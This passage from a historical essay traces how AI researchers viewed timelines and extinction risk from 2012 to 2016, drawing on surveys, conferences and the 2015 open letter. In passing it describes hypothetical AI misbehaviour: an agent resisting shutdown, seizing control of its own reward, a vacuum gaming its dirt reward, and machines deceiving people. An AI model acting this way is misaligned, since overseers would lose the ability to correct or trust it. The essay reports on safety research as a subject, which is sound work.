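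Krueger wrote this account from memory in 2026, after years of campaigning for action on extinction risk. He admits that he does not remember the conversation over drinks very well, but his account of the thread is more reliable because he reproduces his first email. He also has a motive, perhaps unconscious, to remember his opponents as not having done the reading, since that makes their opinions easier to dismiss. His April 2023 magazine article *Facing AI extinction* gave the same explanation, saying that after several cycles of hype most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. His story has been consistent, but it comes from a single witness and concerns a university rather than a company.

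Accounts from inside the companies are scarcer. In a later online discussion, an anonymous employee of a big technology company described machine-learning colleagues who were too busy with practical problems to form their own ideas about the distant future. Some of them found it so hard to make a system do anything useful that they could not imagine one improving itself. The comment is weak evidence because nobody can check who wrote it, but it is consistent with what Krueger found in Montreal.

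### Hidden worry or no opinion

Some researchers certainly had worries that they did not voice. Many would have if fear of colleagues had been the main cause of the silence. Russell said that senior people who had never shown any concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. His remark appears in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's blog, along with more direct testimony. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had written on his website that he was going out on a limb "in the proper scientific circles" by taking the singularity seriously. McAllester had complained that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Krueger also kept his worries to himself when he first arrived in Montreal.

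Russell's remark is the only one of these about a large hidden group, and it is hard to judge how reliable it is because he named nobody and gave no numbers. He was also the professor a worried colleague would naturally approach, so he would have heard from worried colleagues more often than from those with no opinion. Davison and McAllester described the professional harm of speaking about the subject, and did so under their own names.

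Alexander listed ten living researchers who had made strong public statements about superintelligence or its dangers. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, told an FLI conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of everyone present, and that the machines would not be under human control. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group built some of the world's most advanced neural networks, wrote that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. Minsky complained openly that the field had neglected its deepest long-range goals and produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", according to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist. There is no indication that any of them lost a post or a grant for making these statements.

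Alexander's list cannot show that speaking was safe for everyone. He chose people for their high standing, most of whom were or had been professors, and he could not include anyone who had decided to keep quiet. A student or a newly hired engineer had more to fear. He was also willing to include respected scientists at big companies, but he found only Legg. Company staff may have been more reluctant to speak, or fewer of them may have been worried, and the list does not show which.

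Krueger's account suggests that his fellow students were not hiding fears about AI. If they had been, one of them would hardly have asked the whole table about superhuman AI, and Bengio would not have sent his entire group an article on the subject. People in Montreal were free to talk about it. Those who expressed alarm were ridiculed, which was a real penalty, but by Krueger's account the people who ridiculed them were sincere.

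A norm against discussing human-level AI can also work without anyone hiding an opinion. The AI professor who wrote for Prospect would spend a little time on philosophy at the start of an introductory course and then move quickly to technical material, as was typical. The papers at the big conferences were almost all technical too. A student could go from a first lecture to a job at Google without having to consider what would happen if the field achieved its original aim. If somebody then raised the subject, it would sound strange because it was unfamiliar, and the student might well laugh. So the caution that older researchers had learned from the AI winters could have turned into ignorance within a generation.

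The winters also affected what people believed. Slow progress in those years made worries about dangerous machines seem far-fetched, according to *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an article about Russell. Researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to discuss it even without a taboo, as was true of Krueger before he saw Hinton's lectures. The winters therefore discouraged researchers from voicing worries and also made them less likely to worry. Public statements cannot separate these two effects, but anonymous surveys can, because researchers who fear their colleagues' judgment have little reason to hide a worry when their names are not recorded.

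## What researchers believed about timing and danger

In surveys between 2012 and 2016, AI researchers typically saw a 50% chance of human-level machines by around the middle of the century, and on average they thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. In a confidential survey in 2016, 70% of the machine-learning researchers who answered considered the problem behind alignment research at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. Few of them could have been hiding great alarm, and the expectation that human-level AI was decades away explains only part of why they rarely discussed it.

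### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of FHI sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people, and 170 of them (31%) answered. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions, because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" might have linked the questionnaire to a particular group. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

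The respondents came from four very different groups.

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% |
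| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |

The overall results lean towards people who already took AGI seriously. They were the largest group, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI. This matters more for the estimates of danger than for the dates. The most-cited authors gave a median date ten years later than the whole sample, a small difference for a forecast of this kind, but they put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, compared with the headline figure of one in three.

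Respondents could also pick, from a list, the approaches they expected to contribute most to HLMI. About 40% chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest only months earlier, and most respondents did not yet see deep learning as the most likely route to HLMI.

The best evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed comes from the end of the period. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. They contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 responses (21%). They defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined the individual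 forecasts into a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

The survey team kept the survey's purpose out of the invitation so that people with strong views on the subject would not be the most likely to reply. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents had been in the field longer, an average of 11.1 years compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had more citations. These differences probably did not distort the dates much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's forecast. Walsh asked a broader range of experts an almost identical question and got median dates of 2061 from AI researchers and 2065 from roboticists.

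Only 21% of Grace's respondents worked in industry, and she and her colleagues did not report that group's answers separately. Her survey therefore describes the field that companies recruited from, and company staff may have thought differently.

### How firm the dates were

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, 77 years later than the date for HLMI.

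The two answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Different people could have answered each version, so individuals need not have contradicted themselves, but a difference of 77 years is far too large to blame on chance. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of particular jobs that seemed hard to automate. They saw their own job as one of these. Depending on where they had taken their first degree, they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, but surgeons in only 31 to 46.

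Smaller changes in wording also changed the forecast dates. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, while others gave its probability by a given year. Both are ways of asking for the same information, but the first produced forecasts about 29% nearer, after Grace and colleagues adjusted for differences between respondents.

Most researchers probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. When Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI might arrive, 33% answered a little or very little, and 39% answered a lot or a great deal. Krueger had found much less reflection in Montreal, but his first conversations there were in 2013, before Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. All three had happened by May 2016.

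### The case that human-level AI was far off

On 10 December 2015, the day before OpenAI announced its existence, several company researchers argued about timing at a six-hour symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, held at the NIPS conference in Montreal. The symposium's announcement, Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us*, listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main subjects. But one panel discussed "Human-level AI – if, how, and when?", according to *NIPS 2015*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). LeCun, Ng and Legg sat on the panel with Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College, moderated.

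Ng argued that forecasts beyond five years are worthless because even superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, cannot see that far ahead. According to Krakovna, Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about the world more than five years from now cannot rule out general AI in 20 years.

Shanahan's reply shows that Ng's argument is inconsistent with his joke about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. The joke works only if general AI is very far away, which is itself a long-range forecast. Ng could consistently have said that nobody knew when it would come, but then he would have needed another reason to ignore it. His premise better supports a different argument, that people cannot prepare for a machine if they cannot foresee what kind will exist in 20 years. That argument is about whether early research helps, and it would hold even if general AI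 were certain to arrive in 2035.

LeCun compared progress towards general AI to crossing mountains in fog, where researchers can see the nearest peaks but not how many more lie behind them. In *The AI Wars*, her account of the symposium for FLI, Conn (2015) reports that LeCun and Ng both thought another AI winter was likely, in which researchers would meet an obstacle that took years or decades to overcome. LeCun also disliked being asked about human-level intelligence, saying, "I don't know what that means really."

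LeCun's comparison to peaks hidden in fog is a good reason to distrust anyone who says general AI is nearly here. Researchers who solve the last problem they can see will often find another, so forecasts based on known obstacles will tend to be too early. But the number of hidden problems could also be small. The comparison therefore supports a wide range of dates with more weight on the later ones. Grace's respondents gave roughly that, with a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

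Many researchers thought that people who worried about AI did not know how limited it was. In the 2016 survey, 118 respondents rated how far such worries came from misunderstanding AI research, and most gave a high rating. When asked what people misunderstood, 74 wrote an answer. Grace (2017) sorted these answers and concluded that the three leading categories amounted to one view: the successes that outsiders hear about are a large share of everything AI can do, each depends on a carefully specified problem, and a slight change to the task can make the program fail. Researchers with this view considered even a machine that could live successfully as a rat wildly ambitious, so they thought human-level AI was unimaginably far away.

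This led Grace to tentatively move her own expectations later, since the respondents knew the technology better than she did. She also suspected that they had misread the people they were criticising. Many researchers seemed to assume that nobody should worry about something decades in advance, which would lead them to think that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon.

The company laboratories did not agree about timing. In January 2016 LeCun helped to organise a conference on the future of AI at New York University. According to Tegmark's *The Future of AI* (2016), Hassabis hoped for major progress within decades, while Horvitz of Microsoft thought human-level AI might be quite far off because "we know so little about the magic of the human mind". Selman said that a good number of AI researchers could see systems covering 90% of human intelligence within a few decades. Shanahan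 told the audience that the public made two mistakes: thinking that human-level AI was a couple of years away, and thinking that it would never come or was so far off that nobody needed to think about it much.

### The case that it would not be dangerous

LeCun also had an argument that did not depend on timing. At the NIPS symposium he said that people harm one another because of basic instincts, which machines would not have. He saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation or curiosity into a machine.

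This argument addresses the fear, then common in newspapers and films, that a machine will resent or hate people, but not the alignment researchers' view that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a built-in instinct.

Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning specialist and professor at Brown University, made a claim similar to LeCun's. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quotes him as saying that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. Russell would have agreed, since his concern was that a machine could pursue the wrong goal, which does not require it to become conscious or hostile.

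Littman also answered emailed questions from Alexander Kruel, who had interviewed Legg in 2011. Kruel, under the name XiXiDu, ran his interview series from 2011 to 2013 for LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had started (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 interviewees, including Schmidhuber and Orseau. They answered under their own names, so they were less likely to reveal hidden worries than they would have been in a confidential survey. Kruel also published some refusals anonymously. One expert explained that a company had bought his business and its policies prohibited him from taking part.

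The interviews separate beliefs about timing from beliefs about danger. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do around 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2100. He also gave a 90% chance that such a machine would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Yet he put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01%. His low estimate of the danger evidently did not depend on superintelligence being far off, since his answers together make it very likely by about 2100 and put the chance of extinction below one in 8,000 even if it arrives.

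In the same interviews, Peter Bentley of University College London said he wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. He thought the only danger came from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, and that intelligent computers would be very friendly because people were the dangerous ones. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had long been surprised that people were not more concerned about the risks, but he was not worried himself because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. He would presumably have worried if progress had been faster.

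Loaded wording is a weakness of these interviews. Kruel asked for the probability of extinction from "badly done" AI, which he defined as self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. One reader warned that such questions could make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about risk.

Respondents to Grace's survey gave HLMI a median 20% chance of an extremely good long-term effect and a 25% chance of a good one. The medians were 10% for a bad effect and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Opinion was already divided in the 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

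### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

The quarrel over another survey in 2016 shows how easily "far off" could be taken to mean "not dangerous". In March of that year, AAAI polled 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers it had honoured, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI. The anonymous poll's only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, of the 80 Fellows who answered (41%), none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

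Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on Grace's survey, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell was one of the Fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned because Etzioni regarded anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

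Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. Its longest category ran from 26 years to thousands, so Nilsson's forecast and Bentley's would both fall in it. The poll's results were also consistent with the earlier survey, in which the most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of merely human-level AI. More than half of those who answered that survey also gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 authors answered, so this result is weaker than it sounds, but it came from a question about danger, which the poll's results did not.

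They also warned, with a historical example, that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One famous case cannot show how often this happens, and Simon and Minsky had been just as wrong in the other direction by being too optimistic about AI.

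Etzioni answered in November that they agreed on several points, including that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure belief in a threat.

### Whether there was anything useful to do yet

Grace's survey is the only one from the period that separates the importance of the problem from the value of working on it. Respondents read an excerpt from an argument by Russell, who, in Grace's summary, was concerned about machines that optimise a function of *n* variables using fewer than *n* of them. Suppose people care about ten things but mention only eight when they give a machine its goal. The machine may push the other two to extremes whenever this improves its score on the eight even slightly. Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot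 that knocks over a vase illustrates the same problem, because the robot's goal doesn't mention the vase.

Of the respondents, 11% said this was not a real problem, and 19% said it was real but unimportant. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% called it important, and 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Most respondents (63%) thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, while 28% thought it was about as valuable and 8% thought it was more valuable.

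If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought the problem was at least moderately important but a worse use of time in 2016 than other problems. Its difficulty did not put them off, since only 33% thought it was harder than other problems and 26% thought it was easier. The most likely remaining reasons are that the danger seemed distant and that early research seemed unlikely to help. The survey did not ask respondents to choose between them.

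At the NIPS symposium, Legg tried to answer the second of these doubts. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", meaning that newspapers were wrong to imply that the danger was imminent, but that the research problems deserved far more thought and money. He argued that a society approaching such a large change should prepare for its technical, social and legal effects. He also said researchers could immediately start studying how to keep an AI's goals stable and how to interrupt it safely, designing ways to contain it, and turning the thought experiments in books like *Superintelligence* into formal problems.

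Legg's list was more convincing than his general case for preparation because it gave researchers something to try. Orseau and Armstrong published their proofs on interruption half a year later. In 2011 Legg had doubted that such abstract work could make much progress, so he had apparently become more hopeful about it.

Amodei took a position between Legg's and Ng's. At a June 2016 conference on AI safety, organised by the White House and Carnegie Mellon University, he said it was too early to work directly on the long-term dangers, according to an attendee's *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*. He also said that anyone who wanted to reduce those dangers should start with the safety of current systems.

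### Present harms first

Some critics thought the attention to superintelligence was a problem because AI was already harming people. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, argued in 2016 that these present harms deserved attention first. Critics were still making this argument after an AI Impacts survey in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that speculation about the future distracts society from discrimination, lost privacy and damage to workers' rights.

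This objection does not depend on when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers could find out how often errors like those of Google's photo software happened, whom they affected and whether a remedy worked, but they could not study human extinction this way. People harmed by biased software also had less influence over research than the wealthy donors who worried about superintelligence.

Engineers also raised more immediate concerns. At the June 2016 conference, Claire Le Goues, who studied software bugs at Carnegie Mellon, said, "before we talk about Skynet we should focus on problems that we already have". (Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.) Her colleague Andrew Moore worried that an accident in the next year or two could frighten the public and halt AI research, and that many people whom AI might have saved would die as a result.

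Unemployment was the harm that almost all the speakers at the NIPS symposium took seriously. Ng called it the biggest challenge. LeCun thought the world would adapt, as it had after the steam engine, but Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said technology was now changing too fast for that comparison to hold.

The objection that present harms should come first is reasonable advice about priorities, but research on present harms and research on long-term AI competed less than it implies. Farquhar estimated that all the companies together spent $1.6 million on safety research in 2016, too little to have much effect on the budget for anything else. Work on unintended behaviour could also help with both problems, as Marcus suggested when he told the NIPS audience that people had to prepare for better AI and not just for AGI.

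A focus on present harms does not explain why researchers rarely discussed long-term AI. If it did, their papers would have discussed those harms, but Birhane and colleagues found that only two of 100 papers mentioned any possible harm.

### Whether a distant date explains the inattention

Researchers' forecasts put human-level AI close enough to matter to them. The median respondent in Grace's survey had been in the field for six years, so a typical respondent could expect to be alive 45 years later. Suppose HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving in that time and a 5% chance of an extremely bad result if it does. The combined chance is one in 40. This is a rough calculation because it multiplies summary figures from a group whose members disagreed, but few people would call a risk of that size negligible if it included human extinction.

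The regional results also fit poorly with the simple explanation. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74 years. If expecting HLMI sooner made researchers pay more attention to alignment, the research should have been strongest among people trained in Asia. But nearly all the known work took place in the United States and Britain, and Baidu appears to have had none. The comparison is only suggestive, because money and existing institutions also influenced where the work happened, and many respondents trained in Asia had moved abroad.

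One company, DeepMind, is a counterexample. It took six years to form a safety team, even though its co-founder Shane Legg predicted early dates for human-level AI and feared it could cause human extinction.

Researchers probably neglected human-level AI more because they were used to thinking of it as distant than because they had estimated when it would arrive. A researcher who saw programs fail every day could feel that it was too remote to think about. If asked for a date, the same researcher might give one within his own lifetime. The 77-year gap between the answers to Grace's two wordings suggests that the feeling came first and that the estimates depended on what the question brought to mind.

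Even so, more people valued alignment research than worked on it. If the survey's respondents were typical of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted, about 137 authors thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than the field's other problems. Farquhar counted five or six full-time equivalents working on alignment at the three main company laboratories at the end of the same year. Not everyone who valued the research wanted to do it. Ng, for example, had said at the symposium that someone should work on long-term safety but that he did not want to do so himself. Nearly half of the survey's respondents (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less, but many of those who wanted more apparently hoped that someone else would do the research.

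People who kept these opinions to themselves could easily have thought they were alone. The White House conference ended on 28 June 2016, the day Grace's survey closed. The audience there was amused when Horvitz mentioned superintelligence, and the note-taker was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously. The audience included many officials and contractors, and the note-taker spoke to only about a dozen people from outside the organisations worried about extinction, so the room may have been more sceptical than the field. But 39% of Grace's respondents, answering in private, called Russell's problem important or ranked it among the most important in the field. Someone who judged colleagues' views by the audience's reaction would probably have guessed a much lower figure.

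### Forecasts in 2026 and changes of mind

Researchers' expectations changed little in the first few years after 2016. In a survey at the end of 2019, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. In 2023, half the respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

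By 2026 many company leaders expected superintelligence soon, but a panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected much slower progress, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Zuckerberg, who had dismissed Musk's fears in 2016, was one of the leaders who said superintelligence was "in sight", and Meta had a division dedicated to building it. The older surveys are a poor baseline for measuring how much experts' views have changed, because each used a different standard. Müller and Bostrom asked when AI could do most professions, Grace and colleagues asked when it could do every task at a lower cost than people, and the 2019 survey asked when it could do every task or almost every task.

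Bengio's change of mind was the best known among researchers who had dismissed or ignored the danger. He had played down fears about AI on Canadian radio in 2015, but in 2023 he and Hinton warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun and Ng did not join them. Dietterich, who had sat with LeCun and Ng on the NIPS panel, objected to the 2023 survey because he thought asking researchers for a probability of extinction promoted the idea that AI posed such a threat.

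Littman remained unworried. In 2017 he thought people would probably build AGI eventually but that it was very far off, and he did not consider work on its long-term risks valuable, according to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017). In September 2025 he told a podcast from Amii (2025), a Canadian AI institute, that people were in charge and programs were not. He was no longer arguing that AGI was far off. An alignment researcher would answer that whether people stay in charge depends on how they build the programs.

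## How the subject gained acceptance, 2014 to 2016

At the start of 2014, a machine-learning researcher who wanted to work on long-term safety would have struggled to find a grant or a leading deep-learning scientist who publicly supported the work. By the end of 2016 there were grants, workshops and a few papers at NIPS. Advocates had drawn attention to the subject, won the support of respected people and raised money, while AI was visibly improving. Most researchers came to tolerate the work, though they did not share the worry behind it.

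### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, to warn about the real possibility of such machines. The Independent ran a version of their article on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it and its long-term effect on whether it can be controlled at all.

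They also complained that hardly anyone was preparing. They argued that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI. Eugene Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted this passage and the claim that little serious research took place outside four small non-profits. Farquhar's figures for 2014 largely support the claim. One of the four was FLI, so the article also publicised Tegmark's own new organisation.

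Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the back cover. Krueger remembers that AI researchers criticised it widely and often dismissed it as philosophy. He thought none of the criticisms were very good, though he already agreed with Bostrom. In October Musk said that by developing AI "we are summoning the demon", and Hawking later told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Both men sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and Scientific American described them and Gates as responding to an initiative by Tegmark, though this oversimplifies Musk's case because he had heard about the danger from Hassabis in 2012.

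These remarks understandably irritated researchers. Musk and Hawking were outsiders, like most of the people who had given such warnings before, and scientists could not test talk of a demon. Researchers also feared for their funding. At the White House conference on AI safety in June 2016, a US security official, Andrew Grotto, compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely failed to adopt because of a public backlash. He thought the public had ignored the benefits and focused on a few health incidents.

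Researchers found it harder to ignore journalists asking whether their work would destroy humanity than to ignore a philosopher's book. Bengio went on the radio to answer such fears, and other scientists gave interviews or wrote articles. To explain why they were not worried, they had to discuss a question that most had never needed to consider in public. At the White House conference, Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room and said that scientists would have to respond to the concerns of the public and of worried experts.

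The publicity probably made some researchers more hostile. In *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee suspected that most of the audience had first read about the control problem in badly written articles featuring Musk and Hawking. Nobody he met seemed to know the actual arguments. But he was guessing at the cause, and they might have been just as sceptical without the publicity.

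### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Horvitz also helped to measure how public discussion of AI had changed. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to the middle of 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was. The workers also marked any hopes or concerns it expressed, choosing from a fixed list that included people losing control of powerful AI.

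The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

This last result depends on very little data. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, so the baseline comes from a handful of articles in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not really express it. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed 41% of the paragraphs that did express the concern. If the one-vote rule was equally unreliable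 for loss of control, about 45 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Fast and Horvitz also used a trained program to look for the same fear on Reddit, an online discussion site, and found a similar pattern between 2010 and 2015, which gives the trend some support.

The rise in coverage began three years before AlexNet and more than four years before the warnings of 2014, so those warnings cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz did not know the cause, but they pointed out that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about AAAI's 2009 meeting at Asilomar, which Horvitz had co-chaired.

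Their figures also cast doubt on a common complaint among researchers, including Oren Etzioni, that one-sided reporting of the risks was damaging the field's reputation. Hopeful articles easily outnumbered fearful ones in the New York Times, although other newspapers may have been more alarmist. Researchers may have noticed the frightening articles more because friends and reporters asked them about those.

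### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI brought together people worried about AI and sceptics in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, and did not announce the conference until it was over. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Company scientists could therefore discuss superintelligence without being quoted in the press. Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft.

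After a morning of introductory talks, the conference had four long sessions. The first covered jobs and the economy. In the second, Hassabis and others discussed how and when someone might create human-level AI. In the third, Bostrom, Musk, Selman and Tallinn spoke about an intelligence explosion. The fourth covered law and ethics. The organisers left questions about the machines' goals and ethics to the third session, so speakers in the second could discuss dates without taking a position on danger.

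The mixture of topics gave people who thought superintelligence was nonsense a good reason to come. An economist or an expert on self-driving cars could attend for the sessions on their own field and still hear Bostrom. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sat on the law panel. The biographies that Tegmark's institute compiled also list Google employees from public policy and executive communications, so the company probably saw AI's future partly as a matter of public relations.

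### What the open letter asked people to sign

On 11 January, a week after the conference, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 people had signed a letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". By the end of the year, the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures. The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes 13 people from Google and DeepMind, among them Hinton, Sutskever, Norvig and Orseau. It also includes LeCun from Facebook, and Horvitz and Christopher Bishop from Microsoft, but nobody from Baidu.

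Bengio, Hinton and LeCun did not take part in the conference, but all three signed the letter. It was easy to sign because its four paragraphs do not mention superintelligence, human extinction or even human-level AI. Their closest reference to these subjects is the name of AAAI's panel on "Long-Term AI Futures". The letter's central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", would have been hard for software companies to oppose. Tegmark had looked for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who also signed.

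The long-term content was in an accompanying article with the same title as the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). The article covered short-term subjects first, beginning with unemployment, liability for accidents, autonomous weapons and privacy, followed by technical research under four headings. The second half applied the same headings to much more capable systems.

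| Heading | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys certain rules | Proving that a system will still obey them after it has repeatedly modified itself |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for collecting dirt, so it empties its container and collects the same dirt again | A very capable agent that takes control of its own reward |
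| Security | Keeping attackers out | Containing a system that might itself cause harm |
| Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control between a self-driving car and its driver | Designing a system that will not try to avoid shutdown |

This arrangement made the off-switch problem look like a harder version of a problem car makers already had. A sceptic could sign because of the middle column and regard the last one as optional. Russell and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* six times, always in the long-term half. As a result, many people who would not have endorsed Bostrom's book signed up to a programme that drew on it.

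Russell and colleagues asked sceptics to accept very little about timing. They wrote that a modest investment in long-term research was justified if the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was merely "nonnegligible". They compared this to insuring a house, which makes sense even though it probably will not burn down. The comparison works for the probability, but an insurance company pays after a fire, while safety research done too early might turn out to be useless. Anyone who expected this could accept the probability and still refuse to fund the research.

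They also objected to critics who called their agenda "anti-AI", which suggests how defensive the subject's supporters still had to be. FLI was more outspoken with people seeking its funding. Its longer list of suggestions, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has about seven pages on the short term and sixteen on the long term and forecasting. The topics include how to detect whether a machine intends to deceive people.

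### Whether the letter was too weak

The signatures partly support Krueger's complaint about a lack of urgency, since they are poor evidence of what the signers believed. Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni all signed the letter but also played down the danger in public. A company could also do what the letter asked by making its current products more reliable, which it already wanted to do.

A letter that made stronger claims would have had fewer famous signatories, and the famous names made safety research easier to defend. A student whose supervisor called long-term safety science fiction could now reply that LeCun and Hinton had signed a letter asking for research on safe AI. Researchers who had privately thought such research reasonable now knew they could support at least some of it without looking eccentric.

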